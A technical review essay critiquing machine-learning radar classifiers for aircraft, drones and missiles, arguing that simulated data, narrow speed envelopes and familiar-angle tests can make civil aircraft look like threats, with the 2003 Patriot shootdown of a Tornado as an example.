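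The table also limits altitude and speed separately, which allows combinations that no airliner could manage. Airliners may fly as high as 45,000 feet, but at 35,000 feet an airliner flying at 105 m/s would stall, because the air has less than a third of its sea-level density and the wings would produce only as much lift as they do at 58 m/s near the ground. Civilian helicopters may reach 200 m/s, more than twice the top speed that Khawaja and colleagues list for helicopters. If the lower limits apply at every moment, as the penalty formula implies, no aircraft in any class may fly straight and level without a penalty.

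The classifier would not necessarily label a cruising airliner a fighter. RCS is one of the nine features, and an airliner's is usually much larger than a fighter's, so the program might still label it "airliner" or "bomber or airliner". A neural network's output is hard to predict when speed and RCS suggest different classes, in a combination that never occurred in training. Running the classifier on real flights would have settled the question, but the team did not do this.

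An airliner that loses 25,000 feet in five minutes during an emergency descent has a vertical speed of about 25 m/s, which is within the airliner limit of 40 m/s if the limits apply equally to descents. Its forward speed is outside the envelope, but so is its forward speed in cruise, so by this table nearly every airline flight is unusual for most of its duration.

A light aeroplane surveying at 60 m/s is too slow for the small civilian class, which starts at 75 m/s, and too fast for the small drone class. Only the helicopter and fighter classes include that speed. If the aeroplane slows to 45 m/s to take photographs, it falls within the drone class's speed range.

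The bomber has the same unrealistic speed range as the airliner, but misclassifying a bomber as a fighter is much less serious for a defender than classifying an airliner as one. Bombers and fighters are both threat classes, so only the airliner becomes a false threat.

### Why the test could not reveal the error

The same generator produced the training, validation and test flights. Simulated airliners in the test set also fly at 75 to 105 m/s, apart from small violations, so a classifier that has learned to rule out airliners above 110 m/s loses almost no accuracy on this test. Adding more test flights from this generator would only make the same measurement more precise. NASA found how much its classifier's accuracy fell by testing it on data from a different source.

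Correcting the speeds could raise or lower the score. Airliners would be harder to tell from fighters, because their speeds would overlap, but easier to tell from light aircraft. The 88 per cent is therefore not even a reliable upper limit on how well such a classifier could do with a better envelope.

When the team added random noise to the readings, accuracy for type fell from 87.5 per cent to 85.9 at a moderate level, and to 72.6 when the noise was about as large as the readings. This is useful evidence about poor sensors, but a wrong envelope has a different effect, because noise raises some readings and lowers others, while a cruising airliner exceeds the simulated speed in every window.

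*A Novel Air Target Intention Recognition Method Based on Sample Reweighting* proposes handling distribution shift by giving some training examples more weight than others. Reweighting can correct a training set that has too few fast airliners, but not one that has none.

ADS-B data would have offered an easy check on the simulated civil flights. Eight of the nine features can be computed from an ADS-B track or its changes over time, and the team already had a simulated RCS for the ninth. The check would have been imperfect, because ADS-B reports arrive much less often than 50 times a second and the team would have had to fill in the gaps. But even plotting real airliner speeds next to the table's limits would have exposed the discrepancy. Real data is plentiful for the civil classes, so the team didn't need to simulate them without it. Mixing real civil flights with simulated threats would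 have created a new problem, though, because a classifier can learn to tell real data from simulated data instead of civil aircraft from threats.

### How a wrong type changes the intent

The second stage labels each aircraft hostile, suspicious or non-hostile. It takes the beliefs about aircraft type, groups the classes into three threat levels, and combines the level with whether the aircraft appears to be attacking.

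| Threat level | Classes | If attacking | If not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Missile, bomber, fighter | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Medium | Small drone, military helicopter, "bomber or airliner", "either helicopter", "any class" | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Low | Airliner, civilian helicopter, small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The medium level has two possible labels for an attack because the published definitions of "hostile" and "suspicious" overlap there.

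In this scheme, an aircraft is attacking if its distance to the ownship is shrinking and it is pointing roughly toward the ownship. If the aircraft is behind the ownship, both must also be flying in roughly the same direction. The rules set no maximum distance, and what counts as "roughly toward" depends on the positions of the two aircraft.

Ordinary crossing traffic can meet these conditions. Suppose the ownship flies north at 250 m/s and an airliner, 60 degrees to the right of its nose, flies west. The airliner's course is 30 degrees off the direct line to the ownship, within the 60 degrees the rule allows in this position, and the distance between them is shrinking. The third condition doesn't apply because the airliner is ahead. The program would therefore count the airliner as attacking.

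The program labels this airliner suspicious if it identifies the type correctly and hostile if it mistakes the airliner for a fighter. Even after the airliner has passed and is flying away, that mistake changes the label from non-hostile to suspicious.

The cautious answer has a drawback here as well. "Bomber or airliner" counts as a medium threat, so an airliner that crosses the ownship's path may be labelled hostile because the program could not rule out a bomber. A person who saw both possibilities might check for a transponder, but the second stage reduces the set to a threat level.

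The team used the geometric rules to label the simulated windows as attacking or non-attacking, and gave the results of the same rules to the decision tree that predicts intent. The tree mostly has to recover a table of definitions from the inputs that the table uses, so we can learn little from its 93 per cent accuracy about what any pilot intended. Errors in type are an obvious source of difficulty for the tree, but many of them don't change the intent, so accuracy can be higher for intent than for type. For example, a missile that the program mistakes for a fighter is still at the high level.

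Combining the intent estimates over time did not raise their accuracy. The decision tree alone scored 93 per cent, and plain use of Dempster's rule lowered this to 85 because old evidence outweighed a real change in behaviour. The team then measured the distance between the new belief and the accumulated one, and restarted the accumulation when the distance exceeded a threshold. This restored the accuracy to 93 per cent and gave more confident answers. The stage that decides the aircraft's type has no restart because the type doesn't change in flight, so an early mistake can persist.

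### Generated examples of enemy intentions

Another way to handle scarce data is to train a generative model on the few examples available and use it to generate more. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2025) did this in *Air Battlefield Time Series Data Augmentation Model* with 3,520 examples of seven intentions: attack, penetration, interference, feint, surveillance, reconnaissance and retreat. Five of the intentions had 600 examples each, but interference had only 280 and feint 240.

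Each example is a grid of twelve features at six moments. The team turned each grid into a small image and trained a diffusion model to remove noise from these images. To create a new example, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible grid remains. A simplified version with 78.5 per cent fewer parameters produced examples of nearly the same quality.

A separate program recognized the intentions with an F1 score of 96.7 per cent when half of the data was generated, and 99.2 per cent when five sixths was. This increase is weaker support for the method than it appears, because the weakest generator in the study, a variational autoencoder, produced almost the same gain. With its data, the score rose from 95.1 to 97.6 per cent for the same change in proportions, although by the team's own measure its output differed from the original data about eight times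 as much as the better model's did.

If generated examples helped by resembling real flights, better ones should have helped noticeably more. Another explanation is that the test set also contained generated examples, which may be easier to recognize because they are more typical of their class. Cao and colleagues do not say what the test set contained, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

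The 3,520 original examples were also simulated, using a program called the Air Combat Maneuvering Generator, so the diffusion model learned to imitate a simulator. It can fill gaps between the simulator's examples, but it has no real flight data with which to correct errors in the simulator's speeds or tactics. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* uses a similar generator for scarce drone tracks and adds a penalty that keeps the generated motion within physical limits. This removes impossible tracks if the limits are right.

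The list of intentions is the greater danger to civil aircraft because all seven are intentions of an enemy. A classifier trained on this data has no label for a flight without a military purpose. The closest labels for an aircraft flying survey lines would probably be "surveillance" and "reconnaissance", which would be correct in the sense that the aircraft is collecting information about an area.

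### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

Handwritten limits have contributed to a fatal error. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the official inquiry. The Patriot computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF interrogation. Its criteria were "very broad" because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent toward the airfield. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been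 much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot's criteria for missiles involved no learning, but they had the same function as a simulation envelope. They were so wide that they included a friendly Tornado flying normally, at the published speeds and heights for a return to base. In the IIT Madras table, by contrast, the range for airliners is so narrow that real ones fall outside it and into the range for fighters.

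The broad criteria were one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command emphasized the IFF failure and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures.

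That crew had about one minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence reports that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system, with little practice in recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

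## Radar cross-section and range profiles: measured airliners, computed warplanes

In the IIT Madras classifier, radar cross-section (RCS) was the only feature that could have kept an airliner at cruising speed out of the fighter class. An aircraft's echo depends on its shape and materials, so an airliner in an emergency descent still reflects like an airliner. Echoes should therefore protect unusual civil flights from misclassification better than motion does. But an echo also depends on the radar's viewing angle, and researchers often measure the echoes of airliners but compute those of warplanes.

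### Two cruise missiles

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Motyka, Nasalska and colleagues, led from Lviv Polytechnic National University in Ukraine, worked on recognizing missiles by their RCS. In *Radar Target Recognition Based on Machine Learning*, they trained a decision tree on two cruise missiles, the American AGM-86C and the German-Swedish Taurus KEPD 350.

The missile table contains calculated RCS values instead of radar recordings. Each missile has 361 rows, one for every half degree from nose to tail. Each row gives the RCS at 180 MHz, a frequency of the Soviet-designed P-18 radar, and at 350 MHz, with the electric field either parallel to the wings or at right angles to them. The vertical viewing angle varies at random between 7 degrees below the plane of the wings and 1 degree above it.

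The team kept 239 of the 722 rows (33 per cent) for testing. The tree identified the right missile in 202 of them (84.52 per cent). Guessing would be right about half the time.

The test rows were probably very similar to the training rows. The wavelength at 180 MHz is 1.67 m, so a 6 m missile seen from the side has to turn about 4 degrees, or eight rows of the table, before the reflections from its two ends go from reinforcing to cancelling each other. If the team chose the test rows at random, about nine in ten had a neighbour in the training set only half a degree away. A real radar would add noise, which makes matching neighbours harder.

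The tree's main limit, which Motyka and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only two missiles, because every state keeps the RCS of its missiles secret. Russia fires neither of them at Ukraine. The tree also has no class for aircraft, so it would label an airliner as a missile. It could help a crew only after another source had established that the object was one of the two missiles.

One of the missiles is sometimes called stealthy, which the team counts in the model's favour. Stealth makes a missile harder to detect, but once the radar has detected it, an unusually weak echo could make it easier to tell from the other missile.

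### Drones seen from the front

Measured signatures depend on angle too. In *Comparative Analysis of Radar Cross Section Based UAV Classification Techniques*, Ezuma, Anjinappa and colleagues (2021) measured six commercial drones in a chamber and tested fifteen classifiers on the data. Khawaja and colleagues describe this experiment in their survey. The team placed each drone on a turntable and measured its RCS at every 2 degrees of a full circle. They then added random noise to these measurements to make 100 training examples per drone. Several of the classifiers reduced each example to seven statistics, such as the mean, median and largest value.

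In the field, a radar seldom gets echoes from all sides of a drone, so the team repeated the test with only the 120-degree segment around the nose. These are the results for three of the classifiers at 15 GHz with horizontal polarization. At 0 dB the echo is as strong as the noise, and at 5 dB it is about three times as strong.

| Classifier | Full circle, 0 dB | 120 degrees, 0 dB | Full circle, 5 dB | 120 degrees, 5 dB |
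|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tree | 79% | 70.67% | 100% | 87.33% |
| Swerling 3 and 4 (a standard statistical model of fluctuating echoes) | 80.3% | 72% | 100% | 87% |
| Discriminant analysis | 61% | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The tree lost about 8 percentage points at the higher noise level and 13 at the lower one, while discriminant analysis lost none. The 3-point gain for discriminant analysis at 0 dB is probably chance, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 examples, where 3 points is only nine examples.

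The losses have at least two possible causes. The segment contains a third as many readings, so noise averages out less, and it leaves out the sides and the back, where some of the drones may differ most. Ezuma and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the classifiers for the segment. If they didn't, a third possible cause is that the typical echo from the front differs from the typical echo over the full circle.

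Even 120 degrees is a wide range of viewing angles. If a drone flies straight past a radar at 15 m/s and comes no closer than 1 km, the viewing angle takes almost four minutes to change that much. In the ten seconds around the closest point, it changes by less than 9 degrees.

The high scores at 5 dB should also be interpreted cautiously, because the training and test examples differ only in their noise. They come from the same drones in the same chamber, carrying only a camera. A drone carrying a grenade would have a somewhat different echo, as would another drone of the same model with a different battery or propellers.

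Potter, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024), in *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles*, tried to overcome the problem of viewing angle by observing a drone with several radars at once. They trained on randomly chosen angles from chamber measurements of seven drones, taken at 1-degree steps with the rotors still. They then simulated flights, looked up the RCS that each radar would see and combined the results from all the radars. With noise as strong as the echo, accuracy was 35.71 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with a single radar.

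That approach is sensible and should help with civil aircraft as well as drones, but the simulated drones move in a way that makes them easier to recognize. Every tenth of a second, a drone's heading changes by a random amount, typically 12 degrees, and its roll by typically 9 degrees. Over ten seconds, the heading typically changes by 120 degrees and the roll by 90. This tumbling exposes far more of the drone to each radar than steady flight would. The test flights also use the same chamber measurements as the training set, so the classifier is never tested on a drone from an unfamiliar angle.

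### How to compute a range profile

RCS compresses the whole aircraft into one number, while a range profile divides the echo into cells along the line of sight. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Temporal Deep Generative Model for Radar HRRP Target Recognition*, use a model in which the value in cell d is, in simplified form,

x_d = | Σ σᵢ · exp(−j · 4πrᵢ / λ) |.

The sum runs over the reflecting points in that cell. σᵢ is the strength of point i's reflection, rᵢ is the point's position along the line of sight, λ is the wavelength and j is the imaginary unit. The exponential gives each reflection its phase, so reflections within one cell can reinforce or cancel one another, as those from the whole aircraft do in RCS.

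Small turns of the aircraft therefore change the phases, which makes individual cells brighter or darker, and larger turns also move points into other cells. A Yak-42, a Soviet-designed airliner, has a wingspan of about 35 m. If a radar with 37.5 cm cells is directly in front of the aircraft, a turn of 1.2 degrees moves each wingtip by about one cell, one toward the radar and the other away. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) shows three clearly different measured profiles of a single ship, taken at nearby angles.

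To compute a profile, engineers start with a three-dimensional model of the aircraft's surface. Software then calculates the strength and phase of the echo for one viewing angle at many closely spaced frequencies. An inverse Fourier transform converts these values from frequency to distance. The total span of frequencies sets the depth of the cells, and the step between frequencies sets the longest aircraft that fits in the profile without its far end wrapping round onto the near end. The engineers then repeat the calculation for the next angle.

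*HRRPGraphNet* (2024) follows this procedure for the F-15, the F-18 and the IDF, a Taiwanese fighter. The frequencies run from 9.5 to 10.5 GHz, which gives range cells 15 cm deep. The published frequency step of 10 MHz would limit each profile to 15 m, less than the length of an F-15, but the profiles have 501 cells each, which suggests that the real step was finer. The viewing angles cover 60 degrees of azimuth at intervals of 0.05 degrees. The training and test profiles differ by 12 degrees in elevation. This split is harder than a random one, but both sets cover the same 60 degrees of azimuth, so the test includes no view from the opposite side.

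Simulation can make warplane data more plentiful than airliner data. Once an engineer has a computer model of a bomber, generating thousands of profiles takes only computer time, while every measured profile of an airliner requires a real flight past a suitable radar. But the computed profiles all describe the same idealized aircraft, and don't vary with fuel, weapons under the wings, repairs or paint unless someone adds these to the model. The coatings of stealth aircraft are secret, so anyone building a public model of one has to guess at its materials.

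### Airliners in one set and warplanes in another

In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing wanted a classifier that works when an enemy records the radar's pulses and sends back distorted copies to confuse it. They used simulated data for six military aircraft types and measured data for five airliner types, and added simulated jamming to both.

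Bi, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar division a month later in *Teaching Large Language Models to See in Radar*, which tested whether a large language model could recognize an aircraft from a written list of its strongest reflections and a few labelled examples. Their simulated set has twelve types, but they name only three: the F-15, the F-18 and the EP-3E, an American reconnaissance aircraft. Their measured set has three types that researchers have used for years: the Yak-42, the Cessna Citation business jet and the An-26, a propeller-driven transport that both air forces and civil operators fly.

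| | Sun and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computed types | F-16, F-22, B-2, Tu-160, E-2D, An-71 | Twelve, several of them military |
| Computed profiles | 22,806 without jamming | 52,844 per type |
| Measured types | Airbus A319 and A320, Boeing 737 and 777, Bombardier CRJ900 | Yak-42, Cessna Citation, An-26 |
| Measured profiles | 5,661 without jamming | Part of an existing collection |
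| Accuracy on computed profiles | 97.17% | 97.78% |
| Accuracy on measured profiles | 97.26% | 84.44% |

The accuracies for Bi and colleagues come from a conventional support vector machine trained on 20 examples per class, which did better than the language models with that many examples. Their own method, using GPT-4.1, scored 85.56 per cent on the computed profiles and 56.67 per cent on the measured ones.

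Both teams scored the two sets separately. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, which was their aim, but it cannot give a false threat rate. The classifier for the measured set can only mistake an A320 for another airliner, and the classifier for the computed set is never given an airliner. Sun and colleagues could therefore score above 97 per cent on both sets and still not know how often their method would mistake a Boeing 777 for a Tu-160.

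The usual practice hasn't changed since. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again used a twelve-type simulated set and the three-aircraft measured set, and kept them separate. It also gave them different amounts of noise, from −10 to 15 dB for the simulated profiles and from −10 to −5 dB for the measured ones.

A defender who wants to separate airliners from bombers might pool measured airliner profiles with computed bomber profiles, and a classifier could then score well by recognizing which profiles were computed. This is an inference from how the three teams built their datasets, since none of them pooled the two kinds. In ship recognition, Bati and Duru recommend using synthetic profiles to fill gaps in the training library for ships that rarely sail, because there may be too few measurements of them.

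Sun and colleagues' results also show that range profiles distinguish aircraft more finely than speed or altitude does. The A319 and the A320 fly almost identically, and the A320 is less than 4 m longer. The radar's 320 MHz bandwidth gives range cells 47 cm deep, so the difference in length spans about eight cells when the aircraft is nose-on. The classifier was right more than 89 per cent of the time for each aircraft, even under jamming settings absent from its training.

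The 97 per cent figures come from an easier test, in which Sun and colleagues randomly split the viewing angles 8 to 2 between training and testing. Most test profiles therefore probably have close neighbours in the training set. For the airliners, these neighbours may even come from the same pass of the same aircraft, since the team gives the number of profiles but not the number of flights. With new jamming settings, accuracy fell to 84.28 per cent on the computed profiles and 89.00 per cent on the measured ones. Sun and colleagues call this second test out-of-distribution, although it changed only the jamming and kept the same aircraft types.

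Range profiles also identify an airframe but not its owner. NASA, a civilian agency, flies the T-38 Talon for training, but *Air Target Classification Using High Resolution Range Profiles* groups the T-38 with fighters such as the F-22 and the Su-57. The EP-3E belongs to the P-3 Orion family, and civil operators have fought forest fires with P-3s converted to tankers. These tankers fly low, turn hard and return an echo much like a naval patrol aircraft's. A better radar would only raise a classifier's confidence that the airframe is a military type.

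### Tests that include only familiar angles

Guo and colleagues describe a standard test for the three-aircraft measured set. They divided the recorded flight paths into segments and assigned whole segments to training or testing, which avoids the problem of near-identical neighbours within one pass. They used 7,800 profiles for training (2,600 per aircraft) and 5,200 for testing.

The test segments should have different elevation angles from the training segments, to check that the classifier can generalize, but the training segments should also contain "almost all of the target-aspect angles of the test data". Under these conditions, a simple comparison with stored profiles was 59.00 per cent accurate, a linear support vector machine 87.14 per cent, and the best version of Guo and colleagues' own model 93.54 per cent.

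There is a good argument for testing classifiers only at angles covered in training. Profiles change so much with angle that a test with large gaps in that coverage would mostly measure the effect of the gaps, which an engineer building an operational system will try to fill. Software can compute a warplane's profile at any angle, but an airliner's profile can be measured only at the angles it presents to a radar. Routine traffic follows fixed routes with wings nearly level, so a fixed radar records the same few angles day after day.

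Unusual flights are more likely to show the radar the other angles. Suppose an airliner at 35,000 feet is 100 km away and flying across the radar's line of sight. The radar sees it from about 6 degrees below the plane of its wings. If the crew banks 30 degrees to turn off the route at the start of an emergency descent, the radar sees it from 36 degrees below the wings or 24 degrees above them, depending on the direction of the turn. An aerobatic aircraft can show its whole upper surface or belly. A library of level flights doesn't contain these banked and aerobatic views, and a test that avoids unfamiliar angles can't show how the classifier would handle them.

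Dimensions alone show how such an error could happen. The Yak-42 is 36.4 m long and the An-26 is 23.8 m long, so they are easy to tell apart from the front. But when the Yak-42 is at 45 degrees to the radar, its fuselage and wings each extend only about 26 m along the line of sight, which is close to the length of an An-26 seen from the front. A classifier trained on the Yak-42 only from the front and back might then mistake it for an An-26. If the training data included profiles from all around the aircraft, the classifier could learn that a Yak-42's profile is sometimes only 26 m long.

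*Polarimetric Scattering-Structure Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot HRRP Recognition* (2026) quantifies the effect with 56,356 measured profiles of five kinds of ship and a group of reflectors. In each trial, a classifier receives one, three or five labelled profiles for each of three new classes and must recognize other profiles of those classes. In one version of the test, all the profiles come from random directions. In the other, the labelled profiles come from one 60-degree sector and the test profiles from another, with a 60-degree gap between the sectors.

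| Examples per class | Random directions | Separate sectors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.35% | 58.70% | 11.65 points |
| 3 | 74.16% | 63.98% | 10.18 points |
| 5 | 76.60% | 67.25% | 9.35 points |

These figures are for MAML, a common method for training a model to adapt to new classes from a few examples. Five examples per class from the wrong sector gave a lower score than one example per class from a random direction, so more data from the usual angles is a poor substitute for a little data from unusual ones. Earlier training on other kinds of ship, seen from every side, did not make up for the missing views of the new ones.

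The loss for aircraft could be larger or smaller. Ships are longer, but they stay nearly level, so the radar's view changes mainly in one direction. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* can therefore calculate a ship's viewing angle by subtracting the radar's bearing from the ship's heading. Knowing the angle helps a classifier choose which stored profiles to compare with a new one. An aircraft also banks and pitches, and its heading doesn't reveal either. During a sudden turn, the angle estimated from the track may be wrong just when the aircraft's profile least resembles the stored ones.

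The simulated warplane data that Bi and colleagues used also has gaps, covering only 60 degrees of azimuth and 15 degrees above and below level. A fighter turning hard or flying away may fall outside that range. If a classifier were trained on airliners from some angles and warplanes from others, it could mistake an airliner seen from an unusual direction for the most similar warplane, because the training set had no airliners seen from that side.

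### Computed and measured profiles of the same aircraft

An engineer who trains a classifier on computed warplanes needs to know how much accuracy it will lose on real ones. A team could measure this loss by training one classifier on computed profiles of some aircraft and another on measured profiles of the same aircraft, then comparing their scores on new measurements. This test isn't possible with Sun and colleagues' data because no aircraft appears in both their computed and measured sets.

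Bi and colleagues' results come closer, but their training and test profiles always came from the same source. Their support vector machine did better on computed profiles than on measured ones at every number of examples, by between 7 and 13 points. This suggests that computed profiles are easier to classify, perhaps because they cover a narrow range of angles. A classifier trained on computed profiles and tested on measured ones might lose much more than 13 points, or less if the models used to compute the profiles were good.

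Researchers have long worked with both measured and simulated range profiles, as in Portegies Zwart's 2003 Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Aircraft Recognition from Features Extracted from Measured and Simulated Radar Range Profiles*. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* uses a simulated database, as a defender would have to for aircraft that nobody has measured.

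*Air Target Classification Using High Resolution Range Profiles* simulates all its data, so it avoids mixing measured and computed profiles. Its classes include fighters, five missiles (among them the Hellfire and the Maverick), and the three aircraft from the measured set, the An-26, the Yak-42 and the Citation. It checks the simulation by comparing the computed profiles of those three aircraft with published measurements, which is more than many simulation studies do. The comparison supports the software and the radar settings. It gives much less support to the profiles of the Su-57 or the F-22, because correct software can still produce wrong profiles from an inaccurate model of the aircraft.

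A Chinese paper, *仿真数据辅助的雷达HRRP小样本目标识别方法* (roughly, "few-shot radar range-profile recognition assisted by simulated data"), tries to reduce the difference between computed and measured profiles directly. Its method trains the model to make features from the two sources match, both overall and class by class. In one setting, the model has only ten measured training profiles of each of three aircraft, and the rest of the training data is simulated.

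A suitable radar near an airport can easily record ten profiles of an airliner. A defender may also record a Tu-160 that flies close to its airspace, but only from the angles the bomber's crew presents. A few profiles from one side could be used to correct the computed signature for that side, but errors could remain on the others. For a type that has never flown within range, the defender would have no measurements with which to correct the computed signature.

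## Micro-Doppler classifiers and the aircraft they were never shown

A defender who lacks a bomber's signature knows that it is missing, but a classifier must also handle aircraft that its designers never thought of. Many of these are civil, such as autogyros, cargo drones and home-built helicopters. Their rotors and propellers produce micro-Doppler. A network can learn to recognize a short list of drones and helicopters from such signals, but an ordinary network also gives every other aircraft a label from that list.

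### Why an unfamiliar rotor gets a familiar label

Many of these networks compute a score z for each class and pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into confidences that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a network is trained only on quadcopters, hexacopters and birds, and a familiar quadcopter scores 6, 2 and 1 for these classes. Softmax converts these scores to 97.6 per cent confidence in "quadcopter". An autogyro might score 1, −3 and −4, which also gives 97.6 per cent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. It therefore discards any evidence in the lower scores that the autogyro matches none of the classes well.

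An unfamiliar signal can even raise the classifier's confidence. If an unusually large rotor doubled the first three scores from 6, 2 and 1 to 12, 4 and 2, the confidence in "quadcopter" would be 99.96 per cent. An engineer can make the program abstain below a minimum confidence, but that only helps with aircraft that seem to fall between two classes.

Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, recommend that a radar report its confidence in each class, because a drone warning can close the airspace around an airport. This is useful when the object belongs to one of the classes, but when it belongs to none of them, a label such as "quadcopter, 98 per cent" gives an operator less reason to check than "quadcopter" alone.

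### Scoring how unfamiliar an aircraft is

Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate score for how little an input resembles the training data. Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, from Mines Paris and the defence company Thales, compared several ways to compute this score in *Near Out-of-Distribution Detection for Low-Resolution Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2022). They intended the work for air-surveillance radars, whose rotating antennas have to cover every direction at regular intervals, which leaves time for only a few pulses per aircraft.

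The team simulated a 5 GHz radar that sends 64 bursts of 64 pulses, at 50,000 pulses a second. Each burst lasts 1.3 milliseconds, which is too short to separate speeds less than about 23 m/s apart. Much of the evidence therefore comes from how the coarse spectrum changes from burst to burst.

The simulated aircraft resemble helicopters with one, two, four or six rotating blades. Only the number of blades defines the class. Blade size, rotation rate and flight speed vary at random within the same limits for all four classes. Each class has 3,000 examples, a modest number that Bauw and colleagues defend as realistic because a radar company would struggle to collect even thousands of labelled real detections. That difficulty is presumably also why they simulated the data.

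The rotors turn 450 to 650 times a minute, and the blade sizes range from 4.5 to 7. The paper doesn't specify whether these are lengths in metres, but if they are, the fastest blade tips move at 476 m/s, well above the speed of sound. The helicopter that Khawaja and colleagues simulated has 7 m blades that turn only 240 times a minute, which is below this range. A detector fitted to these examples might therefore flag an ordinary helicopter as unfamiliar.

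In each experiment, the team trained a method on one or two classes, which it called normal, and tested whether aircraft from the other classes received higher scores. Four of the methods use no neural network:

- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary that has most of the normal examples on one side.
- An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an example from the rest.
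- The local outlier factor compares how crowded the examples are around a point and around its neighbours.
- Random projections outlyingness looks at the data from many random directions and keeps the example's largest deviation from the median.

Of the methods that used no labelled examples of unfamiliar aircraft, the best were a network called deep SVDD (support vector data description) and two variants of it. To score an aircraft, the program arranges its 64 spectra as an image and blanks out the frequencies with only weak echoes. The network then turns the image into a short list of numbers, which the program treats as the coordinates of a point.

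Before training starts, the program runs the normal examples through the network and fixes their average position as the centre, c. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(1/n) Σ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + a small penalty on large weights,

where Φ(xᵢ) is the point for example i and n is the number of examples. The normal examples gather around c, and the score of a new aircraft is its distance from c.

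In an invented example with two numbers per aircraft, the centre is (1, 2). A normal rotor at (1.3, 2.4) scores 0.5, and an unfamiliar one at (4, 6) scores 5. If 95 per cent of normal examples score below 1.2, an engineer might set the threshold there, and the program would flag only the second rotor.

Nothing in this training pushes unfamiliar aircraft away from the centre. The network could even minimise the formula by mapping every input to c, which the team tried to prevent by changing the weights in small steps. A few labelled examples from another class can help, because each adds a term of 1/distance² to the formula. This term falls from 4 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.04 at a distance of 5, so training pushes these examples outward.

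### What the scores mean for a rare helicopter

Bauw and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar aircraft scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For the four methods that don't use a neural network, the table shows the best result from three ways of preparing the data.

| Method | AUC, one normal class | AUC, two normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random projections outlyingness | 51.1% | 55.0% |
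| One-class support vector machine | 64.7% | 58.2% |
| Isolation forest | 66.9% | 61.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 83.0% | 78.3% |
| Deep SVDD with several centres | 82.3% | 78.3% |
| Deep SVDD with random projections | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Deep SVDD with a few labelled unfamiliar examples | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| The same, with rotated copies of normal examples as artificial anomalies | 95.1% | 93.9% |

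An AUC of 83 per cent is too low for a useful alarm. If the scores of normal and unfamiliar aircraft followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of normal aircraft would catch only about 38 per cent of unfamiliar ones. With an AUC of 95 per cent and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch about three quarters.

When one class was normal, the large gain in the second-last row took only about 27 labelled examples, all from a single other class. The network had therefore seen that class, but it made up only about a third of the test aircraft outside the normal class. Even if the method had separated it perfectly, the AUC for the other two classes must have averaged at least 90.9 per cent, so a few examples of one unfamiliar rotor probably help a network detect others.

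The team also used labelled unfamiliar aircraft to decide which stage of training to keep, even for the networks trained without any. A defender wouldn't have examples of every unfamiliar aircraft, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. When the team added unfamiliar aircraft mislabelled as normal to the training data, equal to 1 per cent of the set, deep SVDD lost only about 2 points.

The meaning of an unfamiliar score for a civil aircraft depends on which class is treated as normal. Bauw and colleagues describe an operator who wants an alarm for particular targets, which makes the threat the normal class. A strange civil rotorcraft then raises no alarm if the method works. But a defender with mostly civil data would have to make civil aircraft the normal class, and unusual ones would stand out, as they do in the Navy prototype.

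The problem would probably be worst for rare types, because common helicopters would supply most of the normal examples. The team used equal numbers of examples for its normal classes and notes that it did not test unequal numbers. The team's classes also differ more clearly than civil and military helicopters do. The civil Robinson R44 and the military UH-1 Huey both have two main rotor blades, so even a perfect blade count would not separate them.

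### Unfamiliar drones in newer work

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, trained a network on known drones and birds and tested it on types left out of its training data. The design uses signals from 5G phone masts in place of a radar transmitter. To add training examples, a generator produces spectra for a given rotor count, blade count, blade length and rotation rate. Two penalties keep the spectra consistent with those values.

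| Types left out of training | Accuracy on the known types | AUC for detecting the types left out |
|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | 93.9% | 24.5% |
| Racing drone, DJI Matrice 600 | 93.0% | 48.9% |
| Racing drone, DJI Matrice 600, fixed-wing drone | 97.3% | 56.4% |

The network classified known types very accurately but was close to chance at detecting whether a type was known. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this weakness. In the first row, the network did much worse than chance because the racing drone usually scored as more familiar than the known types.

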